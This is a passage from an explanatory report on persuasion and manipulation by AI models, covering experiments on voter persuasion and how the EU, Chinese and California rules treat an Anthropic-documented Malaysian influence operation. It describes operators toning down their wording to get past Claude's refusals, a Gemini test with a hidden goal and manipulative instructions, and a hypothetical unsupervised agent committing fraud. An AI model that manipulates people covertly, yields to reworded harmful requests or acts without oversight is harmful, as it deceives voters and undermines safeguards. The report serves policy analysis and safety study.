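Anthropic also separates legal requirements from its own policy. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for manipulation. In the 2025 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but described the capability as "not yet sufficiently understood" to include, as the Future of Life Institute noted.

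Anthropic announced its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 as its answer to SB 53, and listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control as the risks it covered. By July 2026 Anthropic's website also listed harmful manipulation, and described the framework as serving SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". California had not added manipulation to its rules in the meantime, so the Code is the most likely reason for the change.

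xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reports a test score. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) warns that models with a superhuman ability to manipulate beliefs could power disinformation campaigns. To measure this ability, xAI used MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI developed. One model tries to get another to say a secret word within 15 turns without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against Grok 3 Mini, an older and smaller model. Its predecessor, Grok 4, had won 13 percent.

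xAI concluded that a model that does poorly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose significant risks through persuasion. This would follow if the game required the same skills as changing a voter's mind, but no human takes part and nobody's opinion is at stake. Grok 4.20 also did better than Grok 4 on a test of hacking, with a success rate of 53 percent against 43. A more capable model that does worse at the game may simply be worse at word games, and experiments with people would be a better guide to its influence on them.

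## Experiments on how far AI persuasion can move people

In experiments that measure people's opinions before and after they talk to a model, a ten-minute conversation can change political views, often by more than a campaign advertisement does. Whether AI persuasion is a large-scale harm also depends on how many people a persuader could reach and how long they would stay persuaded, and there is much less evidence on both.

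### Opinions before and after a conversation

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then compared the two groups (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). The average effect was 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, according to a *Nature* commentary by Vargiu and Nai (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). It was largest among people who had opposed the model's candidate. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, according to Bailey and Torres (*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

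Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on such a scale in favour of Harris will still vote for Trump, so Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would choose if they had to vote that day. Harris's share rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump model. Before Canada's 2025 election, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, people who had talked to a model supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than people who had talked to his rival's model. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one point.

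*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* the same week, reports much larger trials. In them, 76,977 British adults either talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues or joined a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that a model combining everything that worked would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, also co-led two later studies discussed below.

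### What made the models persuasive

Persuasiveness depended only partly on a model's size. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the same final training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the main training run. A compute threshold, like those in Europe and California, would treat these two versions alike. This bears on the European dispute over the word "specific".

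The researchers also made a small open model more persuasive. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive model without a frontier model of its own. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the method still relied on a much larger model.

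The researchers also compared eight instructions to the model. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values and "deep canvassing", a technique based on listening and sharing personal experiences, both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

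Personalisation, which the EU's entry names as a means of manipulation, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* trials gave models a person's stated opinion and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that remembered a year of someone's conversations would know far more, and these trials don't show how persuasive it could be.

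The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But lying doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

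It is hard to say whether this is the "distortion" that the EU's Code refers to. The models mostly made many one-sided claims, often true ones, instead of exploiting people's emotions. David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, told AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." Much ordinary campaigning also misleads this way.

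### AI against human persuaders

If AI is no more persuasive than existing campaigns, there is less reason to treat it as a new danger. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found the two roughly equal. Their first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, compared an unrelated video, a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented students should pay in-state tuition fees, and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same subject. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a newer Claude model, or slightly more so.

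A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models were clearly more persuasive than people. Participants discussed British policy by text with either a model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary paid volunteers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best of them could win £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the models moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the tournament winners by 7.2, the fundraisers by 6.9 and the volunteers by 4.7.

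The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose only slightly, to 9.7 points, and none of them beat the AI's average. When the AI had to write replies of about 50 words and take about 90 seconds over each, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits, it replied almost at once with nearly 300 words.

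This may explain why Chen and colleagues found no advantage for AI. They based their chatbot's instructions on training materials for canvassers, which emphasized listening and rapport, and it typed fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation. The expert trials used newer models and told them to provide information. Chen and colleagues also compared AI with videos, whereas the expert trials used live text, which favors fast writers. Human persuaders might do better face to face.

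In the expert trials, Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt lied to. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an honest developer gets no commercial or political reward for accuracy, at least within a single conversation.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the first trial, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral conversation. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

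Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, the effect on people's opinions was unrelated to the effect on whether they signed. Supplying information worked well on opinions and also increased signatures, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting them. Models changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but mostly got signatures from people who already agreed. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the United States, where a model that favoured people's own candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points.

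A model that was very good at mobilizing supporters but didn't change their beliefs would therefore not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, though it could fall under the EU's entry if the mobilization involved distortion.

The expert trials also tested donations. Fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. It isn't clear whether the result would hold for larger sums or for votes, where people have more at stake.

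### Testing for manipulation itself

Most of these researchers measured persuasion in general. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) came closer to the regulators' concept in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health. The 10,101 participants were in Britain, the United States and India.

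A third of the participants read one-sided arguments on flip cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy. In one version the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other they told it not to deceive people. The table gives the share of people who at first opposed the position the cards or the model favoured and then switched sides.

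| Subject | Flip cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was more effective than the cards on policy and finance, whether or not it was told to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30 percent of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it had been told to manipulate, compared with 9 percent when it had not. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging other groups was associated with more.

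A company that counted manipulative techniques would therefore rate the version with manipulative instructions as more than three times as bad as the version without them, while a company that measured changes of opinion on policy would find almost no difference. The Code's wording allows either method. The policy result also suggests that most of the influence came from a persistent, one-sided conversation rather than from psychological tricks. Because people didn't know the model's goal, even the version without manipulative instructions arguably involved the undetectable influence that the Code singles out.

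Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act's ban and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but that it would be unethical to cause participants significant harm. Their experiments instead used small bonuses, invented funds and fictitious supplements, and measured only immediate effects. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in nearly every comparison, so a company can't assume that a test result from one country holds elsewhere.

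### Reasons to expect less outside a survey

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers paid people to take part. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. Experiments mostly skip the first step, on which campaigns spend much of their money. The average conversation in the expert trials lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would talk to a stranger who wanted their vote.

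Participants in the *Science* trials could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests they weren't simply being obedient. However, people who sign up for paid surveys may enjoy such conversations more than most voters do. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) gave this as a reason to question how well the results would transfer to real politics. That knowledge could reduce the effect by putting people on guard, or increase it by making them pay attention.

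The effects also fade. The table compares the follow-ups.

| Experiment | Time after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | About a month | Roughly a third of the change in candidate preference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* trials | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Five weeks | 57 percent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert trials on opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14 percent (1.9 points out of 12.9) |
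| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect was still detectable, but the effect of the debaters and other people in the expert trials no longer was. The AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points was small, and it would mostly matter in a very close contest.

Experiments also isolate one conversation, while a real campaign competes with news, friends and the other side's messages, possibly including those from its AI. If both parties used equally good models, their effects might largely cancel out, but a smaller party that couldn't afford one would still lose ground.

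There is little evidence from real elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but these reports show only that people are trying. Even if AI had changed a result, this would be hard to prove, because ballots are secret and nobody can rerun the election without the AI. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the effect is small, though it gives no reason to think the effect is large.

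### How many votes could a campaign shift?

A simple calculation shows which of these doubts matters most:

*votes shifted = electorate × share reached × share moved per contact × share still moved on polling day*

Take an electorate of 10 million. For the share moved, use the 2.13 percentage points by which Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris model raised Harris's vote. They also estimated that about half of such a change remained at the follow-up a month later. A campaign that got one voter in ten to have the conversation a month before polling day would shift:

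10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.0213 × 0.50 = 10,650 votes

The next table varies the reach and the other assumptions. The middle column uses the 14 percent that remained in the expert trials, which measured opinions on policy, not votes. The last column uses the Carney result, on the assumption that it would fade as the American one did.

| Share of voters reached | US effect, one month before polling | US effect, about ten months before | Canadian effect, one month before |
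|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,065 | 298 | 2,495 |
| 10% | 10,650 | 2,982 | 24,950 |
| 50% | 53,250 | 14,910 | 124,750 |

Suppose one candidate leads by half a percentage point, or 50,000 votes. If every persuaded voter switches from the leader to the rival, the rival needs 25,000 of them to close the gap, since each switch narrows it by two votes. On the American figures, the campaign would have to reach about 23 percent of the electorate. If the persuaded voters would otherwise have stayed at home, the rival would need 50,000 of them, and the campaign would have to reach about 47 percent. On the Canadian figures, it would have to reach 10 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

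The inputs are uncertain. The 2.13 points are a before-and-after change, not a comparison with people who had no conversation. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old opinion, the share still moved would be 37 percent instead of 50, and reaching one in ten people would shift about 7,900 votes. When the researchers compared the two groups at the follow-up, they found a lasting effect on voting for Harris but none on voting for Trump.

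Reach affects the result more than any of these uncertainties. Reaching 50 percent of voters instead of 1 percent multiplies the votes moved by fifty, while the most and least favourable assumptions about persuasion in the table differ by a factor of about eight. A campaign that reached 1 percent of voters could decide only an almost tied election.

### Could anyone reach that many people?

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If those estimates cover only the immediate change and half of those persuaded later change back, 25,000 lasting votes would cost $2.4 million to $3.7 million, which many campaigns could afford. But the researchers found that traditional methods were much easier to scale up and concluded that chatbots did not yet pose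 a substantial threat. Cheaper models would reduce only part of the cost, because campaigns would still have to pay for people's attention.

Longer or repeated conversations might make up for the fading. A campaign could return to the same voter every week, or wait until the last days before the election, when the effect would have little time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research, so it is too early to assume that the effects add up.

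Hiding that a chatbot is an AI doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had one chatbot present itself as a human and another as an AI, and the two were equally persuasive. Secrecy might still increase reach, since people who would ignore a party's chatbot may answer someone who seems to be a neighbour. The experiment's result is discouraging for laws that rely on disclosure, such as California's SB 1001, because people who know they are talking to a machine can be persuaded just as much.

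The strongest reply is that whoever controls a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have to pay for attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these assistants each week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to the companies that build them, which decide what positions their models promote. A reach of 50 percent is hard to imagine for a campaign's own chatbot but quite possible for a popular assistant.

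An assistant with a slight political lean would probably have a weaker effect than a model that argues openly for a candidate. If it had one conversation with each of half the 10 million voters, and a tenth of the American effect, it would shift about 5,300 votes. That is fewer than the campaign in the example shifted by reaching a tenth of the voters. But the assistant could have hundreds of conversations with each person, and the experiments don't show what effect that would have.

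Large-scale harm from AI persuasion is therefore plausible but not yet demonstrated. The evidence that models can change opinions is strong enough to justify testing models for persuasiveness before release, but claiming that a chatbot could control the outcome of an election would also require showing how it would reach voters.

### What each rule would need to know

Chinese regulators don't need this evidence, because their filing rules apply to a public chatbot no matter how weakly it persuades. The petition trials come closest to measuring a "social mobilization capability", but the Chinese test doesn't require anyone to measure one.

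SB 53 doesn't count changes of opinion, so only the finance experiments come close to measuring a harm it covers. In them, Gemini 3 Pro persuaded people to divide a hypothetical $1,000 differently and to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their choice. If someone used a model to talk a million investors into a bad fund and they lost $2 billion, the loss would be large enough for California's definition, but the campaign would probably not meet its other conditions, such as the model acting without human supervision. An experiment relevant to SB 53 would have to test whether a model commits fraud or extortion without supervision, rather than how persuasive it is.

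Of the three entries, only the EU's makes the size of the effect matter, and the experiments provide only part of the evidence needed to assess it. They measure the effect on individual volunteers, so any estimate for a "large population" depends on multiplying that effect by the number of people reached, which nobody has observed. Among the experiments discussed here, only Lin's Polish one took place in an EU country. The scenarios that Transluce presented to the AI Office's taskforce could help with estimating reach.

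Experiments have barely tested the entry's other target, "high-stakes decision-makers", because survey platforms can recruit thousands of voters but not finance ministers or generals. Their advisers and greater knowledge of their subject should protect them to some extent. In the expert trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller, though still clear, among people who knew more about the issue. But doubts about reach, which weaken the case for mass manipulation, largely don't apply to a campaign against one minister.

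## One influence campaign tested against the three rules

By August 2026, Anthropic had closed an account that used its Claude models to build and run a political influence service aimed at Malaysian voters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the operation in enough detail to check it against each set of rules.

### The Malaysian operation

Anthropic found clear links between the account and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, which Anthropic believes sold the platform to clients. BBS has denied involvement, and Anthropic didn't name a client, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026).

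The operators used Claude for work that would otherwise take a software team and a newsroom. They had it build a system that used census data and millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies through disputes over race, religion and royalty. They also had it write the software behind about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The software made each account look real for a while before putting it to use. A setting controlled how many artificial views each target received, and one request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account.

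The operators of a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse had Claude rewrite genuine Malaysian stories several times and published them under invented bylines. They also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without attribution. They produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, in one case after identifying a dossier as political defamation, but the operators toned down their wording and continued.

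Nobody has measured any effect on voters. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but those figures come from the operators' own tools. Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe how far a campaign spreads. The operation's content appeared on several platforms, but there was no evidence that genuine communities picked it up.

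Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches operations early, and it can't see what happens after content leaves its models. Still, the low rating fits its other cases. A network it traced to a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles drew little visible response. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion.

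### What the rules required

Anthropic signed the EU's Code, so it had to assess its systemic-risk models for harmful manipulation. It could easily have foreseen a scheme like this one. The operators were trying to distort the beliefs of a large population through deception, which is close to the wording of the Code's entry on harmful manipulation. The entry covers the risk whether or not a scheme succeeds.

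The required tests might not have caught this campaign, though. An evaluator following the entry's emphasis on long conversations would measure how far the model shifts a person's opinion, but these operators mainly needed help building tools for running fake accounts. A test for that would involve coding requests, including ones reworded after a refusal. The operation also didn't need Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, so someone who reads the word "specific" strictly could argue that it isn't a systemic risk.

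The Code requires developers to report an incident only after harm has happened. Its deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Election manipulation isn't listed by name, and a campaign against Malaysian voters probably breaks no such EU law, so Anthropic probably didn't have to file an incident report.

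The Code requires a company to keep the risk acceptable but has no rule about closing a particular account. The AI Office could fine a developer for neglecting its duties under the AI Act, though not for the campaign itself. A developer that hadn't signed the Code might face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2025).

China's filing rules didn't apply, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude to the public in mainland China. Under SB 53, Anthropic had no duty to assess, report or stop the campaign, since nobody died or lost property and people directed the model. But Anthropic's published framework covered harmful manipulation by July 2026, so California's attorney general could in theory have sought a penalty if the company had broken a promise in it.

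None of these rules requires a developer to tell a country that its voters are being targeted. Anthropic disclosed the operation voluntarily on 10 September. A spokesman for Barisan Nasional, a Malaysian political coalition, asked why a private company had found it before the country's own authorities. The communications regulator denied any part in the activity. The operators had pursued a contract with the regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026) reported in mid-November that Malaysia was drafting an AI bill. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that a deputy minister told parliament on 23 November that the investigation had stalled because the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic's reply.

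### The same campaign on each regulator's territory

Where the voters live decides much of the real case. The variants that follow are all hypothetical, and location is no longer an obstacle in them because the voters live in an EU country or in California, or the model is a Chinese chatbot that has completed its filing.

In the EU, the developer would now probably have to report an incident. The misuse of personal data would be a clearer reason to report than the deception, because using millions of Europeans' voter records to target them would very likely breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The developer would have 15 days to tell the AI Office after learning of its model's involvement.

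The Chinese developer would have tested its model for "false and harmful information" before launch, but that test counts bad answers and wouldn't detect a campaign. The rewritten Xinhua articles would have passed easily. After launch, Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires a provider that discovers illegal use to act against the user, for example by suspending the account, and to report the use to the authorities. Running 1,000 fake accounts aimed at a domestic audience would almost certainly count as illegal use. If the provider ignored a serious violation, officials could order it to suspend the service.

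Moving the voters to California changes nothing under SB 53, though the state's older law on bots might apply to the operators.

### If the campaign tips a close election

Suppose the fake accounts reach enough real voters to change the winner. SB 53 still doesn't apply and the Chinese duties stay the same, since neither set of rules depends on how people vote. In the EU, the duty to assess the risk applied before anyone voted. But the developer would find it much harder to defend its conclusion that the risk was acceptable, and the AI Office would have good reason to demand the evidence behind it.

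Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how serious an outcome like this can be. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round in November with about 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the round on 6 December, after declassified intelligence documents had described coordinated TikTok accounts and undisclosed payments to influencers. The court objected to undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the new election, held in May 2025.

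An EU member state had cancelled a national vote, but the affair caused no mass casualties or property damage that SB 53 would count. Rerunning the election cost public money, which is not property damage.

AI's part was uncertain and may have been small. The court mentioned AI, but the published documents were mainly about accounts, payments and TikTok's promotion of the content. No public evidence shows that a general-purpose model wrote the messages, or that the messages decided the result. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and noted that the effect of an online campaign is hard to prove.

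Fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than 9 million separated third place from second, which earned a spot in the run-off. Even a weak campaign could have decided who came second, but proving that it had would have been nearly impossible.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act on 17 December 2024, before the Code existed. Even under the Code, the reporting deadline starts only when a developer learns that its model was involved. If the operators ran a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer might never find out.

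### If an unsupervised agent commits fraud instead

Now suppose an AI agent runs the fake accounts without supervision and uses them to sell shares in a company that doesn't exist, taking $1.1 billion from the public in one coordinated offer.

SB 53 now applies, because this is theft by false pretense, carried out without meaningful human oversight, and the losses exceed $1 billion. If the risk was foreseeable, a large developer should have covered it in its framework and published risk summary. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. It could still have released the model. The maximum penalty for breaking one of these duties is less than a thousandth of what the victims lost.

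In the EU, the loss counts as serious harm to property, so the developer must report it within 15 days. The fraud also seems to fit the entry on harmful manipulation, since it deceives many people into changing their behaviour.

China's filing tests don't measure whether a model can commit fraud, but the provider is legally responsible for what its service writes. If the agent posed as a companion, the newer rules on human-like chatbots would also apply, and they would require the provider to step in when a user clearly faced serious financial loss.

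### If the influence comes from a chatbot's own answers

In this variant, a popular assistant gives millions of people misleading answers about a candidate, and there are no fake accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a similar case on a smaller scale before the 2026 US midterm elections. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas.

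*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation-tracking group GDI, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The rate for ordinary political questions could be much lower, because the researchers chose subjects where such sites had little competition.

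In the EU, the answer depends on whether anyone planned the influence. If a foreign agency fills websites with false stories so that chatbots will repeat them, the agency is strategically distorting beliefs and the model enables it. If a chatbot drifted towards one political party during training, the Code's entry probably doesn't cover it.

China's rules fit this variant best, because officials inspect a chatbot's answers before launch and hold the provider responsible for them afterwards. An answer that damaged the Party's candidate or repeated foreign propaganda about Taiwan would be a serious problem for the company. SB 53 does not cover the assistant, and even if it did, its exception for public information would probably exempt a false story repeated from a website.

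### If the campaign promotes the government's line

In a variation on this case, every account supports the government of the place where the campaign runs. The Malaysian operation did some of this, since it was meant to generate a million views for the prime minister, although nothing published shows that he or his government ordered them.

The results under the Code and SB 53 don't change, because neither depends on whose side the campaign takes.

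The result is reversed in China, at least for the content. Articles praising the Party's policies would pass the filing tests, and the provider would have no reason to treat them as false and harmful. Faking views could still break the algorithm rules, though officials would have little reason to enforce them against a campaign they agreed with. Officials may also run such campaigns themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI described a well-resourced covert influence effort by a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement.

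This is a large gap, because the campaigns that reach the most people often have a state behind them. Anthropic found that operations gained their widest genuine reach through state media. In one Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, most of the content Anthropic sampled supported the country's government or the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A radio station broadcast the operation's content every day. Anthropic rated the operation category four, two levels above the Malaysian one.

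| Variant | EU Code | China | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real campaign, in Malaysia | Assess the risk in advance; probably no incident report | Doesn't apply | No duty |
| Same campaign on the regulator's territory | Assess in advance; probably report within 15 days | Act against the user and report | No duty |
| It tips a close election | Same duties, but the risk assessment is harder to defend | Same duties | No duty |
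| An unsupervised agent takes over $1 billion | Report within 15 days | Provider answers for the content | Assess if foreseeable; report within 15 days |
| A chatbot's own answers mislead voters | Entry applies if someone planned the influence | Testing before launch; provider answers for the content | No duty |
| The campaign promotes the government's line | Same duties | Content passes the tests | No duty |

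Whether the campaign counts depends in the EU on whether someone planned the distortion, in China on whether the content suits the Party, and in California on whether an unsupervised model steals more than $1 billion.
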